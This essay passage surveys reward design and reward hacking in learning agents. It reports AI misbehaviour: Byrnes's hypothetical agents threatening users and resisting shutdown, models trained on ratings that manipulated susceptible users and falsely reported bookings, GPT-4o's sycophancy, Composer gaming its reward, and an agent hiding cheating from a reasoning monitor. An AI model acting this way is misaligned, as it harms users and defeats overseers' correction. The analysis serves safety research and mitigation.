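inner: π(w) = the policy with the highest return under weights w

outer: choose w to make F(π(w)) as high as possible

where π (pi) is the agent's policy and F is the feedback a user gives after living with it. The agent does the inner part, learning from every reading its sensors produce. The outer part needs only an occasional rating, so a little human data can direct a lot of learning.

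The earlier example of a user with three free hours a week shows how this could work. An hour of walking is worth 1 point to the user and an hour of strength training 1.5, but the step count gives them 1 and 0.5. Suppose the app also logs strength sessions, and the reward adds w points for each hour of them, so that strength training earns 0.5 + w an hour. While w is below 0.5, the agent recommends only walking, and the user gets 3 points of benefit. Once w passes 0.5, it recommends only strength training, and the user gets 4.5. If the user's ratings follow the benefit, the outer level will settle on a weight above 0.5, although nobody knew beforehand what strength training was worth. The outer level has to try a big enough change, though, because raising w from 0 to 0.4 leaves the recommendations the same.

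User feedback can also protect things that no sensor measures. If long walks leave a user no time for friends, the user can give the agent a low rating. The outer level then reduces the weight on steps, and the user has time for friends again. This is the best argument for the proposal, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected attributes applies to rewards that stay fixed. Their remedy, letting the user replace the reward at intervals, is similar, and it works only if the agent changes the world slowly and leaves the user in control.

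In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver applies the idea to the paperclip maximiser. He says a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and choose a different mix of signals. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research. He and Sutton also accept in their paper that revising rewards can't guarantee perfect alignment, any more than revising people's targets can.

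Silver and Sutton think the slowness of real-world trials may hold back AI self-improvement. That slowness might also give people more time to correct a reward, but a trial that takes three years to show that a drug works may take just as long to show that it does harm.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, replied to Silver and Sutton in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents of this kind, but he thinks their plan for the reward would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

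In one of his examples, an agent that learns from its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could score highest by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise forever, and by stopping the user from switching it off. It could also attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to lengthen sleep. In another, an agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could copy itself and earn or steal money around the world, in case the money helped. It could then hire tutors, or bribe or threaten the examiner. If the user's feedback counts towards the reward, the agent could force the user to give good feedback.

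For the bi-level version, Byrnes imagines "good" and "bad" buttons that adjust a hundred weights on signals such as body mass index, profit and likes. He argues that every setting of the weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, so a clever way of choosing between settings doesn't help.

His conclusion follows if every setting is dangerous, which he supports with examples and a challenge to readers to propose a reward he can't break. How convincing this is depends on what the agent can do. For an assistant that can only recommend workouts, any weight above 0.5 in the exercise example is harmless and useful. An assistant that could threaten people would need a reward that it can't increase by making threats, and no weighting of heart rate, sleep and steps reliably ensures that. Skalse and colleagues' proof that nearly every imperfect reward is hackable also supports his argument, but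 it doesn't show that the hacks are dangerous.

Byrnes also expects trial-and-error repair to stop working once agents can plan around it, for instance by hiding their intentions and copying themselves elsewhere. Developers might get a warning if an early agent tried to conceal something and failed, but Byrnes expects them to train that behaviour away, believe they have fixed it and carry on. This might not remove the problem because, as he points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught lying.

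In the comments under his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes accepts much of their case for the near future. An agent that never stops learning will correct many of its own mistakes, because an action that turns out badly lowers its estimate of similar actions. The exceptions are actions nobody can reverse and situations the agent deliberately avoids. He also suggests that people could give reward by pressing a button only when they are sure they won't regret it, for example after money has sat in their bank account for a while. He expects this to be profitable until an agent can seize the button.

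Another commenter replies on Silver's behalf that people will have time to improve the reward before any agent can do irreparable harm. Byrnes answers that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. He also doesn't want to shorten the agent's horizon, as MONA does, because he thinks this gives up too much and that long-term goals are probably necessary.

By 25 April, Sutton had replied to Byrnes on X and Byrnes had answered. Byrnes's post also responds to a recent talk in which Sutton asked whether the threat comes from AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or from people's fear of the unfamiliar. Byrnes argues that people can predict the dangers of future agents by reasoning about their algorithms, just as Silver and Sutton's own paper does to predict what those agents will do.

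Sutton's optimism rests partly on a comparison with human society. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which he said that letting AI set its own goals need not be catastrophic, because people with different goals manage to live together. Byrnes's counterexample is the European arrival in the Americas. Europeans could have gained from peaceful trade, but they gained more by killing or enslaving the inhabitants and taking what they had. Both comparisons assume parties whose goals are already set, so experiments are better evidence on whether feedback could change an agent's goals while it is still learning.

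### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In four kinds of conversation, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, asked whether to try something risky such as smoking, asked political questions, or asked an assistant to book a trip when its booking tool didn't work.

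The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been safety-trained and at first behaved well in almost every setting. After a few rounds of training on ratings, it encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It told people that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to discourage them from travelling by mentioning the weather. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour.

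In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy test more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose good advice satisfies 80 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement satisfies 10 per cent of ordinary users and all susceptible ones.

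| Policy | Share of all users satisfied |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.8% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2%, good advice for the rest | 80.4% |

The targeted policy scores higher, and a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement. Giving each user a separate reward, as Silver and Sutton suggest, would not help the susceptible 2 per cent, because the feedback meant to correct the reward would be their own approval.

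The obvious safeguards were disappointing. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice in therapy conversations. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, but those tests had barely detected the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Byrnes's point about getting caught seems to apply, although these models were far too weak to plan how to evade their developers.

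The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the conditions that rewarded manipulation. They concede that one of the four settings is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to show more harm. However, they cite a 2024 study with real people by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval taught models to mislead the people checking their answers.

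The experiments also trained the model on ratings directly, whereas Silver and Sutton's main design uses ratings only to adjust the reward. Feedback that only adjusts three weights can't teach an agent which phrases work on a lonely user. But Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that the feedback can also be seen as the agent's overall objective, with the grounded reward as a tool for reaching it. An agent built that way would have the same incentive as the models in the experiments.

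Even the main design has a weaker version of the problem. The outer level keeps whichever weights lead to satisfied users, whether the agent earned that satisfaction or talked users into it. A long-term health coach would be well placed to talk users into it. Paid raters are strangers to the model, as Williams and colleagues note, so it can't tailor its manipulation to each of them, but a coach would know its user's moods, habits and medical history.

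### An update that users liked

The same signal also misled OpenAI with real ChatGPT users. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

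Before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the positive results.

The episode lasted five days. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

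Silver and Sutton could fairly cite this as an example of trial and error working as they expect. But an automatic outer level that followed the trial users' ratings would also have released the update, since those users seemed to like it. OpenAI reversed it after staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days and decided the model's behaviour fell short of their expectations. Restoring the old model also did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so harm to even one in ten thousand of them would have affected 50,000 people.

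In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users eventually tire of flattery. It would not have helped Alice, in Carroll and colleagues' example, because she ended up sincerely content with the diet she had wanted to give up.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, provides a more encouraging case. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on real users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test, users of the retrained model sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and its edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to stay in the code.

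Composer also found two ways to game the reward. The training system discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers then began counting those examples as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before the model stopped editing altogether.

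Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make hacking harder to hide, because they want their work done and complain when it isn't. This is a company's account of its own product, but the argument is plausible for code, where users often find out within an hour that something doesn't work. Few of Silver and Sutton's other examples give feedback that quickly.

### When correction works

Correction has to finish before the harm becomes permanent. Measured from the moment a fault begins, this means

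time to notice + time to repair < time until lasting harm

For the typical ChatGPT user, the correction took about five days, and a few days of flattery probably did little lasting damage. A heart patient on the drugs in the CAST trial could suffer irreversible harm within months, and it took a trial with hundreds of patients on placebo for anyone to notice the danger. When harm can't be reversed, correcting the reward protects only future users.

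The inequality also assumes honest feedback. An agent that can influence what its user thinks or reports can delay detection indefinitely or misdirect the repair. The behaviour Byrnes warns about affects both terms on the left, because an agent that hides what it does is harder to catch, and one that has copied itself is harder to repair.

| Reward | Would the person giving feedback notice the harm? | Could people reverse it? | Would repair come in time? | Could the agent influence the feedback? |
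|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | Often not. Angina improved on ivabradine even where the drug may have raised the risk of a heart attack | Not a heart attack | Doubtful without a trial | Yes, by reassuring the user |
| Sleep duration | Tiredness, yes; less deep sleep, probably not | Mostly, but not always a broken hip | For tiredness, yes; for a fall, no | Yes, and sedatives can also cloud the user's judgement |
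| Step count | Usually, as sore legs or lost evenings | Mostly | Usually | Only a little, if it can just send short prompts |
| Spanish exam results | Late, perhaps on the first trip to Spain | Yes, with more study | Usually, at the cost of wasted months | Yes, by making pupils feel they are learning |
| Profit | Customers would, but the owner gives the feedback | Refunds are possible; lost trust is harder to restore | Only if complaints reach the owner | Yes, if the owner relies on the agent's reports |
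| Carbon dioxide level | Lost jobs, yes; the agent's part in them, perhaps not | Partly; lost schooling is hard to make up | Doubtful, since many governments may have to agree | Yes, if it advises the people who judge it |
| Headache relief | The pain, yes; an untreated injury, no | Depends on the injury | Not if the injury worsens unseen | Yes, and the user's report is the only record |

Step counts come closest to meeting all the conditions. Exam results meet them fairly well, because a badly taught pupil can still learn the language later. Heart rate is the worst of the health measures because a user can feel fine while the risk grows, so collecting ratings more often would not help.

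When the reward is profit, user feedback fails for a different reason. The harm may be obvious to a customer who can't get a refund, but the owner sees only a higher balance and gives the agent a good rating, which reinforces the fault. Ratings from customers would help, but El and Zou trained models to win over an audience, and their results show that an agent can also learn to mislead the people who choose between sellers.

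Most of the answers in the last column are there because the agent talks to the person who rates it. The Taipei algorithm that chose Python problems could not do this, and HeartSteps can send only a short suggestion. Silver and Sutton's assistants would hold conversations over months or years. If training also taught them to side with whoever grades them, as o3 increasingly did in Højmark and colleagues' tests, they would try to raise the user's rating as they would any other score.

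The table could also change for the worse even if the reward stays the same. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to take on longer tasks and return to their users every few hours or less often. They think feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This is reasonable for software, where users can usually go back to the old version of the code. But a health agent that checks in once a month can't return its user to the state they were in a month earlier.

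## Which designs reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

When user feedback comes too late or the agent can influence it, designers have to limit the damage in advance. They can change what the agent is rewarded for, limit how hard it pursues the reward, or protect the measurements from interference. Nearly all of these designs sacrifice some performance.

### Combining several measures

Silver and Sutton's fitness reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps, so no single reading determines the reward. But if the reward adds the measures with fixed weights, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, and the agent will raise whichever is easiest.

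Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for every 1,000 steps and 2 points for every 10 minutes of recorded sleep. Its user, who already sleeps well, has a free hour each evening. A walk adds 6,000 steps, worth 6 points. Lying awake in bed adds about 40 minutes to the sleep tracker's total, worth 8 points, so the assistant recommends lying in bed. Halving the weight on sleep reduces the reward for lying awake to 4 points, so the assistant recommends the walk. But the reward for an hour of real sleep also drops, from 12 points to 6, the same as for the walk, so the assistant no longer has a reason to send an exhausted user to bed.

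In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) used simulations where the proxy was already a weighted sum. The traffic proxy combined speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The pandemic proxy combined infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly restrictions changed, but left out political cost, which the true reward weighted as heavily as infections. Agents that optimised these sums without any other safeguard did far worse than an ordinary policy.

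Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. In a text-writing task, Liu and colleagues found that such an ensemble improved only slightly on the model they started with. An extra measure helps most when it covers something the others omit, such as evenings with friends. The agent is then less likely to neglect it, but developers must add another sensor or survey and choose another weight.

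### Hard limits and capped rewards

Constrained reinforcement learning avoids the choice of weights. The agent solves

maximise G, subject to C ≤ d

where G is the return, C is the expected total of some cost and d is the most the designer will accept. A fitness assistant could maximise steps while using no more than five evenings a week, and no number of extra steps would justify a sixth.

The agent will usually treat the limit as a budget and use all five evenings, much as the chemical plants ran at their capped waste rates. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, robots without limits drove through hazards to reach their goals, while robots with limits mostly stayed close to those limits but earned less reward. *Correlated Proxies* objects that constraints only replace the difficulty of writing a good reward with that of listing everything worth protecting.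 A limit also needs a measurement, which the agent can game or falsify like any other.

Capping the reward is simpler. If steps beyond 10,000 a day earn nothing, the agent has no reason to push its user to 40,000. Merely making the reward smaller would not change the agent's preferences. The cap does not affect how the agent reaches 10,000, so it can still earn reward from false entries or from steps the user takes shuffling around the kitchen. An agent that expects to reach the cap on 98 days in 100 could even forge steps to make sure of the other two.

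### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder kind of optimiser, the quantiliser, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the training plans that doctors recommend. It ranks the actions by expected score on the proxy and picks one at random from the top share q, for example the top 10 per cent.

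Choosing this way makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm therefore has a limit:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Suppose one plan in 10,000 would do 500 units of harm and the rest would do none. In the worst case, the dangerous plan also has the highest score.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of the dangerous plan | Expected harm |
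|---|---|---|
| At random, as doctors do | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Always the highest score | Certain | 500 |

The bound holds for any form of harm, including gaming, tampering and neglect, provided that the base distribution rarely includes the dangerous behaviour. But the agent can do no better than the best plans that doctors already recommend, and usually does a little worse.

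The bound weakens when the agent makes a new choice every day. Suppose a user skips dinner one day in ten, and those days give the best heart-rate readings. An agent that bases each day's advice on the top tenth of days will tell the user to skip dinner every day. Under the user's old habits, the chance of skipping thirty dinners in a row was one in 10³⁰. Designers can avoid this by quantilising whole plans instead of single days. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to long sequences of decisions and shows that computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

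*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilisers with full optimisation and plain imitation of human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. In another, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. Quantilisers beat the optimisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey also shows that the quantilisers' guarantee requires a proxy that errs mainly by overrating behaviour, and that imitation is safer if the proxy can also underrate good behaviour without limit.

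*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested quantilisers against false readings. In a small grid, one square gave a reading of 1 but was worth nothing, while one to four accurately read squares were worth 0.9 each. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false square and earned a true reward of at most 0.03. The quantiliser explored the grid, then chose at random among the squares with high readings. Its true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 with four accurate squares, depending on its threshold, but only between 0.05 and 0.38 with one. Quantilising therefore protects against tampering only when honest ways to score well outnumber dishonest ones. Honest ways may not be in the majority for a profit-seeking agent that has run out of willing customers.

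*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies systems that improve a language model's answers without retraining, by selecting for high reward when someone uses the model. It proves that reward hacking is inevitable in this setting and provides a method for calibrating how strongly to select for reward.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Many developers start from a policy they trust, such as ordinary human driving, and penalise the agent for moving away from it. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and two colleagues, derives a guarantee for this method. The paper counts an agent as reward hacking if it serves the goal less well than the trusted policy would. The guarantee depends on r, the correlation between proxy and goal across the situations and actions that arise under the trusted policy, and r must be above zero.

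Proxy and goal can disagree completely in situations that the trusted policy never reaches. Optimisation tends to find those situations, so the researchers penalise the agent for reaching them. They measure the distance between two policies by

χ² = Σ μ² / μ₀ − 1

where μ is how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there, and μ₀ is how often the trusted policy does. The square makes the penalty very large for anything the trusted policy rarely does. They then prove that

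gain on the goal ≥ (1/r) × (gain on the proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy. The agent maximises the part in the large brackets.

Suppose a user has three kinds of days. A rest day scores 0 on both the proxy and the goal, and a moderate walk scores 1 on both. An exhausting march scores 2 on the proxy because of its many steps, but −1 on the goal. If the user ordinarily rests on 50 per cent of days, walks on 49 per cent and marches on 1 per cent, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.83.

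| Plan (rest, walks, marches) | Gain on proxy | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty | Gain on goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary habits (50%, 49%, 1%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More walks (20%, 79%, 1%) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| A march every day (0%, 0%, 100%) | 2.87 | 5.48 | −2.61 | −2.85 |

A march every day scores highest on the proxy alone. With the penalty, the agent recommends more walks, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.29 on the goal.

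The researchers compare situations as well as actions because small changes in action can add up. In their glucose simulation, an agent could give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, so that every dose looked normal while the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, no penalty based only on differences in action can guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent, which may explain why the usual penalty on actions works well there. A health agent that acts for months is more like the agent in the glucose simulation, because its small changes can also add up.

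The table shows the median score on the true goal, where higher is better. Scores for traffic and glucose are in thousands. For the insulin agent, Pan and colleagues used patient cost as the goal and health as the proxy, but *Correlated Proxies* reverses them.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
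| Penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty for different situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on the goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Comparing situations prevented reward hacking in all three simulations. In traffic and glucose, it also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true goal would have brought. In the pandemic it achieved only 11 per cent, so there the penalty mostly prevented harm. These scores are for the best of several penalty strengths. Liu and colleagues point out that the researchers identified that strength by its score on the true goal, which a real designer cannot see.

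Liu and colleagues retested the method on the same simulators and found that agents trained with it still sometimes entered situations the trusted policy never reached. The separate network that recognises such situations had been trained too little, and training it for longer helped. They also propose training the agent against the worst goal consistent with the stated correlation. This improved worst-case results and usually made them steadier, while performance on the true goal stayed competitive. Designers still have to guess the correlation, and the researchers found no principled way to choose it.

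This design is probably the best-tested, and it can address all three failures if the trusted policy rarely games, tampers or neglects. But if a better plan requires reaching a situation that the trusted policy never reaches, the penalty is infinite and the agent can't use that plan. Like MONA, the design therefore rules out some of the discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope for.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

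Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that an agent should treat the reward it receives as a clue to what its designer wanted. Designers choose a reward that works in the situations they have in mind. The agent can therefore work backwards, giving each possible goal w the probability

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × v(w)) / Z(w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w) is the probability of the goal before the agent sees the reward. The term v(w) is how well the stated reward's behaviour would serve that goal in the designer's situations, β is how skilled the agent assumes the designer to be, and Z(w) corrects for goals that any reward would have served.

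Suppose a designer tests a step reward only on people who walk up to 10,000 steps a day. The results fit two possible goals equally well, so the agent gives each a probability of one half. Under the first goal, every 1,000 steps is worth 1 point, no matter how many the user walks. Under the second, the same is true up to 10,000 steps, but injuries make 40,000 steps worth −10 points. Sending the user out for 40,000 steps is worth 15 points on average, compared with 10 points for 10,000 steps, so an agent that maximizes the average chooses the dangerous plan. An agent that judges each plan by its worst plausible outcome chooses 10,000 steps.

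The method therefore requires risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, including comparing each situation's reward with that of a familiar reference point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a robot in a grid world. Its designer had rewarded it for reaching a target and preferring dirt to grass, but had never considered lava. A robot that followed the reward literally drove through lava, while the team's robot went around it. In another version, some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as a target on another, and the team's robot went to a target that both sensors identified. A health agent could be similarly cautious when a watch and a chest strap give different readings.

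The method reduces gaming and neglect in unfamiliar situations, but it also avoids unfamiliar options that would have been good. It needs a list of possible goals that includes the real one, and such a list is easier to write for a grid world than for a person's life. It does little against tampering. Everitt and colleagues (2017) prove that an agent that treats rewards as evidence can still fail badly if it doesn't know how the readings relate to the truth. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, to detect and reduce reward hacking.

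### Penalties for side effects

Instead of listing what to protect, a designer can charge the agent for changing the world at all. The reward becomes

r − λd

where d measures how different the world is from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the price of change. The penalty addresses neglect, because it could protect a user's Thursdays with friends even if nobody had thought to mention them.

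Defining d is difficult. In a 2018 paper, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward the agent puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty. A fitness assistant with the same penalty could get its user fit and then encourage them to lapse.

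In 2020, Turner and two colleagues tested a penalty for changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals, using SafeLife, a grid game where patterns of cells grow and die. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with a modest loss of performance. But people use an AI fitness coach to change their lives, and a penalty strong enough to prevent every side effect would also discourage the coaching.

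### Audit measures and random inspection

Comparisons with separate measures revealed inflated exam scores in Kentucky and overstated waiting-time results in English hospitals. Developers could likewise check an agent's reward against a separate measure.

Everitt and colleagues worked out in 2017 how many sources of reward information an agent needs to learn its true reward when some readings are false. One source is enough if it is certain to be correct. Otherwise, if up to q sources can be wrong, the agent needs more than 2q sources and can accept the majority reading. For example, it needs five sources if two can be wrong. This assumes that the correct sources agree and that no single fault affects more than q sources. If five wrist trackers all mistake lying still for sleep, a majority vote would favor their readings over a sleep laboratory's correct one.

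Expensive checks become affordable when the developer inspects only a random sample of an agent's records. If 5 per cent of the records are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The developer can then stop the agent and repair the reward. Random inspection works better for an agent with thousands of users than for one that serves a single person.

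Inspection can also deter tampering, but rare checks require large penalties. Take the earlier assistant that earns 8 points a day by honest coaching and 15 by forging steps. If inspectors check a share p of its days, cancel the points for a forged day and deduct a fine F, forging stops paying when

p > 7 / (15 + F)

With no fine, inspectors must check 47 per cent of days. With a fine of 55 points, 10 per cent is enough.

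Esther Duflo and colleagues showed in 2013 that an auditor's independence also matters. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and remeasured a sample of their readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI agent should therefore have no say in who audits it or which records the auditor checks.

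Penalizing an agent based on an audit makes the audit part of the reward, so the agent has a reason to game the audit too. Developers can keep the audit independent by using it only to decide when to stop and redesign. But if they keep retraining until the audit looks good, they are still selecting agents for their audit results, though more slowly.

### Sensors that reveal tampering

A sensor can add a digital signature to each reading, using a secret key that the agent cannot access. Anyone can then check that the reading came from that device and that nobody has changed it since. If an agent edited the step records, the altered entries would lack a valid signature, and the reward program could reject them.

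Signatures can't show that the sensor measured the right thing. Lorries in the European Union carry digital tachographs, which record driving time so that inspectors can check drivers' rest breaks. The gearbox sensor encrypts its signal, but some drivers placed a magnet beside it to make a moving lorry appear parked. Someone who put a phone in a rocking cradle would likewise produce false step counts with valid signatures.

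This protection reduces performance only slightly, because the agent can still read the data it needs for its advice. But it addresses only one form of tampering. The designer must also deny the agent access to the reward program, and a signature cannot show whether the user felt pressure to report that a headache had gone.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's reasoning

Most of these designs still judge the agent by what it visibly does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. A designer can reward actions as well, but Byrnes's problem of undetected lies would remain.

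He therefore wants research on rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls rewards that depend only on visible actions and the state of the world "behaviorist", and argues that they eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate. He thinks the human brain works differently. People can take pride in a kind act that nobody sees, because imagining a friend's approval is itself rewarding. To give an agent a similar reward, its reward function would need access to its thoughts.

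In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read a coding agent's written reasoning, and penalised the agent in training for planning to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Written reasoning is only a partial record of what a model computes, so a reward based on the model's internal activity might work better, though an agent could learn to game that too.

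In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes observes that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook typically devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He offers no solution. Early stopping seems too crude to him, and he expects that finer limits on how far training shapes an agent's desires would create their own problems. He suggests studying how the brain's reward system produces compassion and respect for norms. His account of that system is a hypothesis, and he says testing it will take much more experimental data, including detailed maps of the brain's connections.
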